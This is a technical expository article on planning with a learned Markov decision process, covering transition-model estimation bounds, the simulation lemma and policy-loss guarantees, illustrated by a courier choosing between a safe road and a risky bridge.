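# Acting on a learned Markov decision process: how errors in the transition model become errors in decisions, and when they must be bounded in the worst case

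## The problem: choosing actions when the transition probabilities are unknown

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state, picks an action and collects a reward. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Engineers and operations researchers use MDPs for inventories, robots, medical treatment and investment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop. The state includes the contents of the customer's basket and the customer's willingness to keep shopping, the action is the product the shop suggests next, and the reward is the profit at checkout. If the shop knew how likely each customer was to respond to each suggestion, it would face a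 pure planning problem, which a computer could solve without further data. Real shops seldom know these probabilities, so they have to estimate them from past customers, and the estimates will be somewhat wrong.

The effect of errors in the estimated transition probabilities depends on which actions they concern. An estimate can be very accurate on average but badly wrong about an action the plan relies on. Anyone who offers a safety guarantee for such a plan must therefore specify whether it assumes accuracy on average or in the worst case.

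### States, policies and values

An MDP consists of states s, actions a, rewards R(s,a) and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. For each state-action combination (s,a), or pair for short, the kernel has one row of probabilities that add up to 1. Theorists commonly assume that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) point out in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* that having to estimate the rewards as well would not change the order of magnitude of the data a learner needs.

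A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of all the rewards it will earn, where a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The value obeys a simple recursion:

V(s) = R(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) V(s'), with the sum over next states s'.

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A policy is optimal if its value from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy, and every finite MDP has an optimal policy.

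If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, though later rewards still add to the value. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that with the same limit on rewards, the first (1/(1−γ))·log(1/(ε(1−γ))) steps account for all but ε of the value. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 460 steps.

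One more quantity links a policy to the places where it spends its time. The occupancy of a pair is the discounted share of time that the policy spends there, (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a). The shares add up to 1, and the value of a policy is its average reward under these shares, multiplied by the effective horizon. (Conventions differ. In the lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* the factor 1−γ is missing, so the total there is 1/(1−γ).)

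Now take a courier who chooses a route every morning. The road pays 0.8 and is safe. The bridge pays 1, but each crossing carries a probability p of stranding the courier for good, after which every reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.99. The courier has only one real choice to make, so only two policies need comparing, the road every day or the bridge every day. The road is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. The value of the bridge solves V = 1 + 0.99(1−p)V, so

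V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1−p)).

That is 100 if p = 0 and about 50.25 if p = 0.01. The two routes are equally good when p is about 0.0025. Over a horizon of a hundred days, a p of 0.01 halves the value of the bridge, because a courier who crosses every day spends about half the discounted time stranded.

### Estimating the kernel and planning on the estimate

The obvious estimate of the probability of moving from the pair (s,a) to s' is the observed frequency, which is the number of such moves in the data divided by the number of visits to (s,a). These frequencies form the learned model. The model's L1 error at (s,a) is the sum, over next states, of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. This error lies between 0 and 2 and is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

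Certainty equivalence is the simplest way to use a learned model. The learner computes the optimal policy for the estimated MDP and follows it as if it were certain that the estimate was correct, as Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe. Control engineers use the same term for replacing each random quantity with its expected value and solving the resulting deterministic problem, as the lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) explain. Planning on a learned MDP instead keeps the randomness and assumes only that the estimated probabilities are correct.

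Suppose the courier inherits a log of 100,000 transitions, of which only 100 are bridge crossings, and none of those failed. The true p is 0.01. Such a log is not unusual, since a bridge with that failure rate gives 100 successful crossings in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The frequency estimate of p is 0. In the learned model the bridge is worth 100 and the road 80, so certainty equivalence picks the bridge, whose true value is 50.25. The value gap, the difference between what the learned model predicts for a policy and what that policy earns, is 49.75 for the bridge. The policy loss, the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the one chosen, is 80 − 50.25 = 29.75. Both result from an L1 error of only 0.02 at the bridge (0.01 too little on "stranded" and 0.01 too much on "back home").

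The data include few bridge crossings because earlier couriers nearly always took the road. In an MDP, the policy that gathers the data also determines what can be learned from them. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues stress that this differs from ordinary statistical learning, where the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

More crossings would correct the courier's mistake. After 10,000 of them, the log would contain about a hundred failures, the estimate would almost certainly lie between 0.007 and 0.013, and the courier would choose the road. This is estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate at the state-action pair in question. Misspecification arises when the true kernel lies outside the set of models the learner considers, so some error remains however much data the learner collects. *Model approximation* gives the example of a stock manager who plans with the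 wrong distribution of customer demand. The bound on the manager's loss is proportional to the distance between the assumed distribution and the real one, and does not depend on the number of observations. The courier would be in the same position if the bridge were dangerous only in high wind and every model under consideration ignored the weather. Even with unlimited data, the courier would then learn only the average risk, which is wrong for both windy and calm days.

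Researchers have questioned the assumption of exactly known probabilities for nearly as long as MDP theory has existed. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, objected that practically all applications took the probabilities as given, and instead put prior distributions over them, either over a short list of candidate matrices or over each row of a single matrix. Martin (1967) continued the Bayesian line in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, added a game-theoretic version in which the planner maximises the value under the least favourable probabilities, an ancestor of today's robust planning. All these methods were limited by the computation they required. Van Hee (1978) reported that Martin's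 examples with two states and two actions had already proved very time-consuming, and that Satia and Lave counted four states and two actions as "moderate-size". In learning theory, guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of endless data until Kearns and Singh proved finite ones. Their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the required precision, and the proof uses a "simulation lemma" that converts model error into value error. Later work has mostly refined the estimate of how much data is needed. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trace this work, including a lower bound that Azar and colleagues proved in 2013, up to the 2020 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that plain certainty equivalence already needs about as little data as any method can, over part of the range of precisions. That result assumes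 a learner who can sample every state-action pair at will, which the courier with an inherited log cannot do.

### Five meanings of "the model is accurate"

Someone who calls a learned model accurate may have any of these in mind:

1. On average: the L1 error is small when averaged over pairs as often as the data contain them.
2. Per pair: for each pair taken alone, a stated error bound holds with probability at least 1−δ.
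3. At all pairs at once: with probability at least 1−δ, the bounds at every pair hold together.
4. For the value of every policy: the value gap is small whichever policy one picks.
5. For every reward function: planning on the learned model gives a near-optimal policy whatever rewards someone later attaches to the states and actions.

The courier's model has an average error of only 0.00002 over the data. The road always leads back home, and the model has that exactly right. Its only error is 0.02 at the bridge, a pair that makes up a thousandth of the log. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020) defines an average that counts every pair equally. Over the courier's two routes, that average would be 0.01, five hundred times as large for the same model. The data-weighted average is a fair forecast of how well the model will predict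 more days like those in the log, but the days will be different once the courier decides to cross the bridge every morning.

A per-pair bound at least treats the bridge separately. Any p up to about 0.03 would produce 100 clean crossings at least 5% of the time, so a 95% confidence bound has to extend to about 0.03, which leaves room for the true value of 0.01. But with a thousand pairs and a 95% bound for each, up to fifty bounds can be expected to fail, with no way to tell which. The 95% confidence level gives no protection if the policy relies on a pair whose bound has failed. We therefore need all the bounds to hold at once, which is what "uniform bound" means.

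A uniform bound guarantees that every interval contains the true value, but it does not limit how wide the intervals are. The courier can already compute such intervals from the existing log, with a very narrow one for the road and one from 0 to a few percent for the bridge. The bridge interval is still useful because it extends past the break-even point of 0.0025, which shows a cautious courier that the log is not enough to choose between the two routes. Uniformly small error is a much stronger requirement, since the L1 error must be below the same small number ε at every state-action pair. Achieving this would take more crossings, not more analysis of the existing log. In this example, an L1 error just under 0.015 at the bridge would have been enough, because the estimate of p would then have been above 0.0025 and the courier would have stayed on the road.

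Tarbouriech and colleagues show why uniformly small error is desirable: if the largest L1 error over all state-action pairs is at most ε, the optimal policy of the learned model loses at most on the order of ε/(1−γ)² in the true process, for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. But a learner can spend most of its effort on one pair with very noisy outcomes, even when nothing of interest happens there. They compare such a pair to a television showing static, which always shows something new to a learner that seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict. In a large MDP, estimating every pair accurately may be impractical.

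Accuracy about values is closer to what the planner wants. *Certainty Equivalence* shows that if the value gap is at most g for every policy, the policy loss under certainty equivalence is at most 2g. In the worst case, the learned model undervalues the best policy by g and overvalues the chosen one by g. The courier's model has a gap of 0 for the road but 49.75 for the bridge, so it is not accurate for every policy. A small gap for every policy is sufficient for a good decision but not necessary. If the bridge's reward were only 0.5 a day, the model would value the bridge at 50 when it was worth about 25, and the courier would still be right to take the road, which is worth 80.

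Values also depend on the rewards, which is why the last meaning differs from the one before it. Suppose a stranded courier still earned 1 a day. The bridge would then be worth 100 at every p, so a model with p = 0 would give the exact value of both policies even though its transition probability for the bridge was wrong. If stranded couriers were not paid, the same model would overstate the bridge's value by half its prediction. A learner that does not yet know the task needs protection against such changes in the rewards. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. The learner first explores without any rewards. It is then given reward functions, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must produce a near-optimal policy for each from the stored data alone.

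This does not require small error everywhere, because Jin and colleagues show that the learner can ignore states so hard to reach that no learner could collect enough data about them. In their example, the best policy for reaching one such state succeeds with probability one in a million. With bounded rewards, whatever happens there can change the expected total by at most a millionth of the horizon. The learner cannot ignore the stranded state in the courier's world, because a courier who crosses the bridge every day has a 63% chance of ending up there within a hundred days. Exploration meant to serve every reward function would therefore have to keep sending couriers over the bridge until some of them were stranded.

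## From data to error bounds: one pair at a time and all pairs at once

The amount of data needed for each kind of accuracy depends on how the learner collects it. The easiest case is a simulator that returns an independent next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, use this case as a baseline because it removes the problem of reaching a pair. P̂(s'|s,a) denotes the observed frequency of s' among n such draws at (s,a).

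A state-action pair with no draws still needs a row of transition probabilities in the learned model. *κ-Explorer* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) gives every next state the same probability in that row, by convention, since there are no data to estimate it from. For a bridge nobody had crossed, with stranding as one of two possible next states, this would put the risk of stranding at one half.

### The error in one row

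Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which Devroye (1991), in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, states in its general form, limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. For a single probability p and its observed frequency p̂ after n draws, it becomes

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Pinning down one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 draws. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number.

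A row contains S probabilities, one for each next state, and the L1 error adds up the mistakes in all of them. Weissman and co-authors bounded it in 2003. In the form that follows from the restatement by Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, the bound is

P(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The exponential factor comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the factor 2^S − 2 comes from counting sets of next states. The L1 error is twice the largest amount by which any set's observed frequency exceeds its probability, so it can reach ε only if the excess for some set is at least ε/2. For any given set, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^S sets, but the frequency cannot exceed the probability for the empty set or the set of all states, which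 leaves 2^S − 2. Adding up the limits for these sets gives the bound.

For S = 50, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, solving for n gives (2/ε²)(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) = 200 × (34.7 + 3.0), or about 7,530 samples for one pair. The 95% confidence requirement accounts for only about 600 of these, and the number of states accounts for the rest.

As Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018) recall in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, any method that must work for every distribution over S outcomes needs on the order of S/ε² samples, so a better proof could not remove the factor S. Mardia and colleagues found tighter bounds for large S, but only when there are fewer than about 1.25 samples per state. With 50 states, that means at most 60 samples. With so few, the older bound cannot guarantee an L1 error below 1.07, and the largest possible error is 2.

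Some rows are much easier to estimate than others, though. Gu and colleagues bound the expected L1 error by c/√n, where c is the sum over next states of √(P(1−P)). A row that spreads its probability evenly over 50 states has c = 7, the largest value possible for 50 states. The row for the courier's bridge, with a 1% chance of stranding, has c of about 0.2.

### Making the bounds hold together

Suppose the learner draws 7,530 samples at each of the 200 state-action pairs in an MDP with 50 states and 4 actions. Each pair's L1 error then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1, so on average up to ten of the 200 errors could exceed it. If each error had exactly a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1, independently of the others, all 200 would stay within 0.1 only about once in 28,500 attempts.

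The L1 bound is conservative, so the real number of failures would usually be far lower. After 7,530 draws, a row with equal probabilities for 50 states typically has an error of about 0.064 and hardly ever reaches 0.1. But these figures apply to that particular row, and a planner who has only the 200 separate guarantees must still allow for the ten failures.

The standard remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of K pairs gets a failure allowance of δ/K, the chance of any failure is at most δ. This holds even if errors at different pairs depend on each other. The requirement becomes

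n = (2/ε²)(S ln 2 + ln K + ln(1/δ)).

For K = 200, the new term, ln K, is 5.3, and n rises to about 8,590 samples per pair, 14% more than for one pair alone. Adding another 200 pairs without adding states would require only 139 more samples per pair.

A different proof, by Wolfer and Kontorovich, makes it easier to see why bounding all pairs at once takes so little extra data. They split the L1 error into its average, which is at most √(S/n), and a fluctuation around that average, which stays below √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1−δ. At 7,530 samples, the limit on the average is 0.081. The limit on the fluctuation is 0.028 for one pair at 95% confidence, and 0.047 if the bounds for 200 pairs must all hold together at that confidence. Stricter confidence raises only the fluctuation limit, which is the smaller of the two here.

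Filling every row, however, takes many samples. At 8,590 samples each, 200 pairs need 1.7 million. With 100 states instead of 50, each pair needs about 15,660 samples and the whole MDP needs 6.3 million. The total grows roughly as S² times the number of actions, because adding states both lengthens each row and adds more rows.

### The error against one value function

A planner uses a row to compute the expected value of the next state, so the error in that value at a pair is (P̂−P)V, the average of V(s') under the estimated probabilities minus its average under the true ones. If V is a single function fixed in advance, P̂V is the sample mean of n independent numbers V(s'). Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies, and the error bound no longer depends on the number of states.

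With γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. An L1 error of 0.1 then guarantees that |(P̂−P)V| is at most 5, which is the L1 error times half the range of V. The table compares two ways to guarantee this bound of 5 at all pairs at once with 95% confidence, assuming 4 actions. One bounds the L1 error, and the other bounds (P̂−P)V directly for one fixed V.

| States | Pairs | Samples per pair through the L1 error | Samples per pair for one fixed V |
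|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 8,590 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 71,400 | 2,260 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 696,000 | 2,720 |

The direct requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A bound on the L1 error covers every possible V, including the worst one, which equals 100 wherever the frequencies overstate the probability and 0 wherever they understate it. A function chosen without looking at the sample would match the errors this way only by chance.

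Hoeffding's inequality requires V to be fixed in advance, and this condition is easy to violate. Jamieson points out that the optimal value function of the true MDP satisfies it because that function, though unknown, does not change with the sample. The value function of the policy computed from P̂ does change with the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. Planning can still succeed with far fewer samples than the kernel has entries, as proofs that get around this difficulty show. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this result for logged data.

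### Rare failures

The courier's bridge is one of the easiest rows to learn as measured by L1 error, and the expected error is already below 0.1 after four crossings. But an error of 0.02 was enough to send the courier over the bridge. A small L1 error is reassuring only if the tolerance is based on how much error would lead to a bad decision, which may be very little when failure is irreversible.

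The 100 clean crossings in the log, with their upper bound of about 3%, are far too few. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives an example of the same problem, in which a hospital short of monitored beds puts low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. None of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients are too few to distinguish a risk of zero from one in fifty.

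To justify taking the bridge, the courier has to rule out every failure probability p at or above the break-even point of 0.0025. If p were at that point, n crossings would all succeed with probability (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% at n = 1,185. The courier therefore needs about 1,185 crossings without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the bridge is the better route. If one crossing fails, the courier needs about 1,880 in total.

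General-purpose bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality are too loose here. With an observed frequency of 0, Hoeffding's would require about 235,000 crossings for the same certificate, because it allows for the variance of a fair coin, which is much larger than that of a rare event. The usual normal approximation has the opposite problem, giving intervals that are too narrow when there are too few failures. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) proves that count-based estimates become approximately normal as data accumulate, even if the logged actions depended on the entire history. But after 100 crossings without a failure, the estimated standard error √(p̂(1−p̂)/n) is exactly 0, so the interval has zero width.

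Requiring all the bounds to hold at once also increases the data requirement proportionally more for rare events. If the bridge is one of 200 pairs whose bounds must all hold, its failure allowance drops from 0.05 to 0.00025, and the requirement rises from 1,185 clean crossings to about 3,280. The requirement still grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, but it has no large S term to make that growth relatively small.

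A certificate can also be hard to obtain when the bridge is the better choice. At p = 0.001 the bridge is worth about 91, well above the road, but 1,185 crossings would pass without a failure only 31% of the time. The other 69% of the time, the courier would have to keep collecting data. If one transition in a thousand in the log is a bridge crossing, even the first 1,185 crossings take about 1.2 million transitions.

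### One long trajectory

Most learners cannot choose which state-action pair to sample. Each transition in their data starts where the previous one ended, so successive states depend on each other and the number of visits to each pair is random.

Wolfer and Kontorovich study this for a Markov chain, which is what an MDP becomes under a fixed policy. They ask how long a single trajectory must be before the L1 error is below ε in every row. Up to constants and logarithms, a length of

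S/(ε²π*) + t_mix/π*

is enough. Here π* is the long-run share of time the chain spends in its least-visited state. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the chain is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, wherever it started. (Wolfer and Kontorovich state the result with a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap, whose inverse is at most twice the mixing time.)

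They also prove that no method can avoid the S/(ε²π*) term. Their hard case is a chain with one rare state whose row could be any of many nearly identical distributions. Only visits to that state help tell these distributions apart, and the chain visits it in only about a fraction π* of its steps. With 50 states, ε = 0.1 and equal visits to all states, S/(ε²π*) is 250,000. If the chain visits one of the states only once in a thousand steps, the term is 5 million, however well the data cover the other states.

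The mixing time adds to the required length but does not multiply the 1/ε² term. Wolfer and Kontorovich's proof uses a construction by Billingsley (1961) that explains why. Each state has an endless list of next states, drawn independently from that state's transition distribution. Whenever the chain is in state s, it moves to the next unused entry on the list for s. The resulting trajectories have the same distribution as those of the original chain, and the first n entries on each list are independent. Dependence between successive states affects how many entries the chain uses from each list, but not how the entries are distributed.

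The transitions seen at a state are no longer independent draws once we condition on the state having had exactly n visits. For example, if the state often leads back to itself, a high count is a sign that it did so unusually often. The proof therefore bounds the error for a whole range of counts. A learner can do the same with a further union bound. Covering every count up to a million adds ln(10⁶), or 13.8, to the bracket in the formula for n, which raises the requirement in the 200-pair example from 8,590 to about 11,350 visits per pair.

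Such bounds let a learner compute a valid error interval for each row from the visit counts alone, without knowing the mixing time. Gu and colleagues use bounds like these that hold for every pair at every moment of the exploration. Predicting how long the record must be does require the mixing time, which is hard to estimate from the record. Wolfer and Kontorovich note that in some regimes estimating the pseudo-spectral gap takes as much data as estimating the whole transition matrix. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves nearly matching limits for a less pessimistic measure, which averages over the states a trajectory passes through.

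Bounds with explicit constants also exist, but the constants are large. Leskelä and Dreveton (2025), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, cover any number of independent trajectories. For 50 equally visited states, an L1 error of 0.1 in every row and 95% confidence, their constants give about 100 million transitions, whereas independent draws would need about 416,000. Leskelä and Dreveton do not expect their constants to be sharp, and the factor of 240 is due more to the proof technique than to the use of trajectories. In their simulations with 10 states, slow mixing made the estimated long-run distribution much worse, but the errors in the transition rows stayed small as long as all trajectories followed the same kernel. If some trajectories follow a different kernel, the bound contains an extra term that more data from the same mixture does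 not remove.

In *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study a learner that sees only noisy observations of the state and plans using the last m of them. A single trajectory with length of order 1/ε² is enough for the estimation part of their guarantee. But they assume that every action can lead from every state to every other with at least some fixed probability, which rules out hard-to-reach states. Even under this assumption, the required length grows exponentially with m.

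*Markov Metrical Task Systems* (2026) needs no such floor. It studies a system that incurs a cost when it reconfigures itself as requests arrive from a Markov chain. The aim is an average cost within ε of the best possible. The trajectory length depends on the number of request types but not on the frequency of the rarest, and the mixing time appears only in a term of order 1/ε. A rare request contributes little to the average cost, and the system's choices cannot make it more frequent, whereas the courier can choose to cross the bridge every morning.

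A learner who controls the actions can try to even out the visits. Gu and colleagues do this with an exploration bonus that grows with c/√d, where d is the share of visits a pair has had so far. Their method approaches the smallest achievable worst-case value of c/√d. Minimising that value is a questionable goal for safety, because it gives more visits to noisy rows. If the learner could divide its visits freely between the bridge and a pair whose outcomes are spread evenly over 50 states, it would visit the bridge about once for every 1,240 visits to the noisy pair.

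Their guarantee also requires that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Wolfer and Kontorovich likewise assume that the chain keeps returning to each of its states. The courier's world meets neither condition, because a stranded courier never gets back. One courier's record therefore contains at most one failure and nothing informative after it. If a courier is stranded on the hundredth crossing, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.00025 to 0.037, which includes values that make the bridge well worth taking and values that make it much worse than the road. Narrowing that range requires the records of many couriers.

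## From model error to value error: the simulation lemma

Errors in a learned model matter to a planner only through the values computed from it. The simulation lemma limits how wrong those values can be. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward and ε_T the largest L1 error at any state-action pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy and every starting state

value gap ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

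The proof takes a few lines. Fix a policy, and let V be its true value and V̂ its value in the learned model. As before, PV and P̂V are the expected values of the next state under the true and the estimated probabilities. Subtracting the recursion for V̂ from the recursion for V gives, at each state,

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂).

The reward term is at most ε_R. The middle term is at most γ times the L1 error times half the range of V. Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), this is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The last term is a discounted average of the gaps at the next states, so it is at most γG, where G is the largest gap at any state. Therefore G ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γG, and solving for G gives the lemma.

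For γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes a value by at most 1, whereas an L1 error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities at every state-action pair could change it by up to 49.5. A wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs. A wrong transition can put the policy in a state where all the later rewards differ too, and this can happen at any step, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. The lemma also requires the error to be small at every state-action pair. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this is hard to achieve or even to assess in practice, since training reduces an average over the data.

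### What Kearns and Singh needed it for

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma to decide when an exploring learner has enough data about a state. Their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), treats a state as "known" once the learner has tried every action there often enough. It then plans on a partial model that keeps the known states and replaces all others with a single absorbing state that gives zero reward. The simulation lemma guarantees that returns in this partial model are nearly right. Either some policy achieves a near-optimal return without leaving the known states, or some policy has a good chance of reaching an unknown state soon, and the learner can find whichever exists by planning on the partial model. The model therefore needs to be accurate only at known states.

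In their version of the lemma, Kearns and Singh measure the error of each transition probability separately. An error of 0.001 is negligible for a probability of one half but is ten times as large as a probability of 0.0001. They therefore set aside all paths that cross a transition with probability below some threshold β. With N states, the chance of crossing such a transition within T steps is at most βNT. On the remaining paths, an error of α in a probability is a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps. Balancing the value errors from the two groups of paths gives β = √α, and α must then be of the order of (ε/(NTG))², where ε is the permitted value gap and G is the largest possible return.

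This is enough for a polynomial guarantee but requires too many visits to be practical. The number of visits grows with 1/α², and therefore with the fourth power of NTG/ε. For 50 states, 460 steps, a largest return of 100 and a permitted gap of 1, it is on the order of 10²⁵ per action, before constants. The L1 form of the lemma, combined with the sample formula for 200 pairs, needs about 2.1 billion.

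### The exact worst case

Even the L1 form overstates the value error when model errors are large. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the usual proof, which adds ε_T/2 to the misplaced probability at every step without limit. With ε_T = 0.02, the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and keeps growing, although misplaced probability cannot exceed 100%.

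They instead track how much the state distributions of the true process and the learned model overlap when both follow the same policy. Let P_t(s) and P̂_t(s) be the respective probabilities of being in state s after t steps. The overlap m_t is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it starts at 1. If the true and learned transition distributions differ by at most ε_T in L1 distance, they overlap by at least 1 − ε_T/2, so each step preserves at least that fraction of m_t. Therefore m_t ≥ (1 − ε_T/2)^t, a lower bound that shrinks towards 0 but never becomes negative.

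The value gap follows by adding up the steps. On the overlapping part, expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, which has probability 1 − m_t, one process may earn 1 and the other 0. The difference at step t is thus at most 1 − (1−ε_R)m_t, and the discounted sum gives

value gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

This bound cannot be improved under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that attains it. One process has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, each returning only to itself. In the other process, the good state has reward 1 − ε_R and leads to the bad state with probability ε_T/2. The values of the good state in the two processes differ by exactly the bound.

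The courier who believes that p = 0 is in this situation, with home as the good state and stranded as the bad one. The rewards are right, so ε_R = 0, and ε_T = 0.02. The classical bound on the value gap is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost nothing. The tight bound is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75, which equals the actual gap. Lobel and Parr interpret the transition error as a change in the discount factor, because discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the process with probability 1−γ at each step. The risk of stranding lowers the courier's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the effective horizon from 100 days to about 50.

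For γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Largest L1 error | Classical bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 90.8 |

The tight bound is much better than the classical one only where the guarantee is already poor. As Lobel and Parr point out, the classical bound is the best linear approximation to the tight one for small errors. Guaranteeing a value gap of at most 1 requires an L1 error of about 0.0002 under either bound, so the squared horizon is not an artefact of the proof. The tight bound mainly rules out impossible results, such as an error of 990 in a value that cannot exceed 100.

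### From the value gap to the policy loss

The lemma compares one policy in two processes. A planner wants to compare two policies in the true process: π*, which is really best, and π̂, which is best in the learned model. Adding and subtracting the model's predictions splits the policy loss into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is optimal in the model. Each of the other two is at most the largest value gap, so the sum of all three is at most twice that gap, as stated earlier.

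For the courier, the brackets are 0, −20 and 49.75, which sum to the loss of 29.75, well below the general limit of 99.5. The loss is smaller than the value gap because part of the overestimate only offsets the road's real advantage.

The factor of two is still needed in general. Suppose two routes both pay 1 a day. One is safe, and the other strands a courier with probability 0.0002. The model puts both risks at about 0.0001 but rates the dangerous route slightly better, so the courier takes it. The model undervalues the safe route by 0.98 and overvalues the dangerous one by 0.96, so the courier loses 1.94, almost twice the larger of the two errors.

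Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) show in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* that closeness between the model's optimal value function and the true one does not bound the policy loss, although some earlier work used it to measure model quality. In the courier's example, a model that valued the bridge at 80 and the road at 50.25 would have the optimal value exactly right and would still send the courier over the bridge.

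### Errors count only where the policy goes

The simulation lemma charges every policy for the worst error anywhere. An exact formula shows what a particular policy pays. Assume that the rewards are known, and let d(s,a) be the policy's occupancy of each pair in the true process. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the identity, which with its sign is

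V̂ − V = (γ/(1−γ)) Σ d(s,a) · (P̂−P)V̂(s,a), with the sum over all pairs.

It follows from the same recursion as the lemma, without using any inequality. The value gap at a state is the one-step error there plus the discounted expected gap at the next state. Expanding this recursion along the true process gives a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy encounters it, with discounting.

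A policy that crosses the bridge every day has an occupancy of 0.5025 at the bridge, because it spends the rest of its discounted time stranded. The model puts 0.01 too much probability on returning home, which has a value of 100 in the model, and 0.01 too little on being stranded, which has a value of 0. The one-step error is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the value gap is 99 × 0.5025 × 1 = 49.75, as expected. A policy that takes the road has an occupancy of 0 at the bridge, so the error there does not affect its value. When stranded couriers still earned 1 a day, the one-step error was 0, so the wrong probability caused no value gap.

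The identity also holds with the roles exchanged, using the occupancy in the learned model and the true values. In the model the courier never gets stranded, so the occupancy of the bridge is 1, while the true value of being at home is only 50.25. The gap is again 99 × 1 × 0.5025 = 49.75. This form is useful because a learner can compute occupancies in its own model, while the true ones are unknown. Jiang argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such properties of the learned model.

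Replacing the one-step errors by L1 errors gives

value gap ≤ (γ/(2(1−γ)²)) × the L1 error averaged under the policy's occupancy.

This is the classical bound for known rewards, with the largest error replaced by an average. For the courier, the average is 0.5025 × 0.02 = 0.01005, so the bound is 4,950 × 0.01005 = 49.75, which is tight. The classical bound of 99 was too high only because it counted the bridge's error on every day of the horizon, including days the courier spent stranded.

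A small average error can therefore be enough for a value guarantee, provided the average is weighted by how often the policy being evaluated visits each state and action. In the courier's log, the data-weighted average was 0.00002, about five hundred times smaller than the average under the new policy, because the bridge makes up a thousandth of the log but half of the new policy's occupancy. The gap between the two averages depends on how well the data cover the policy.

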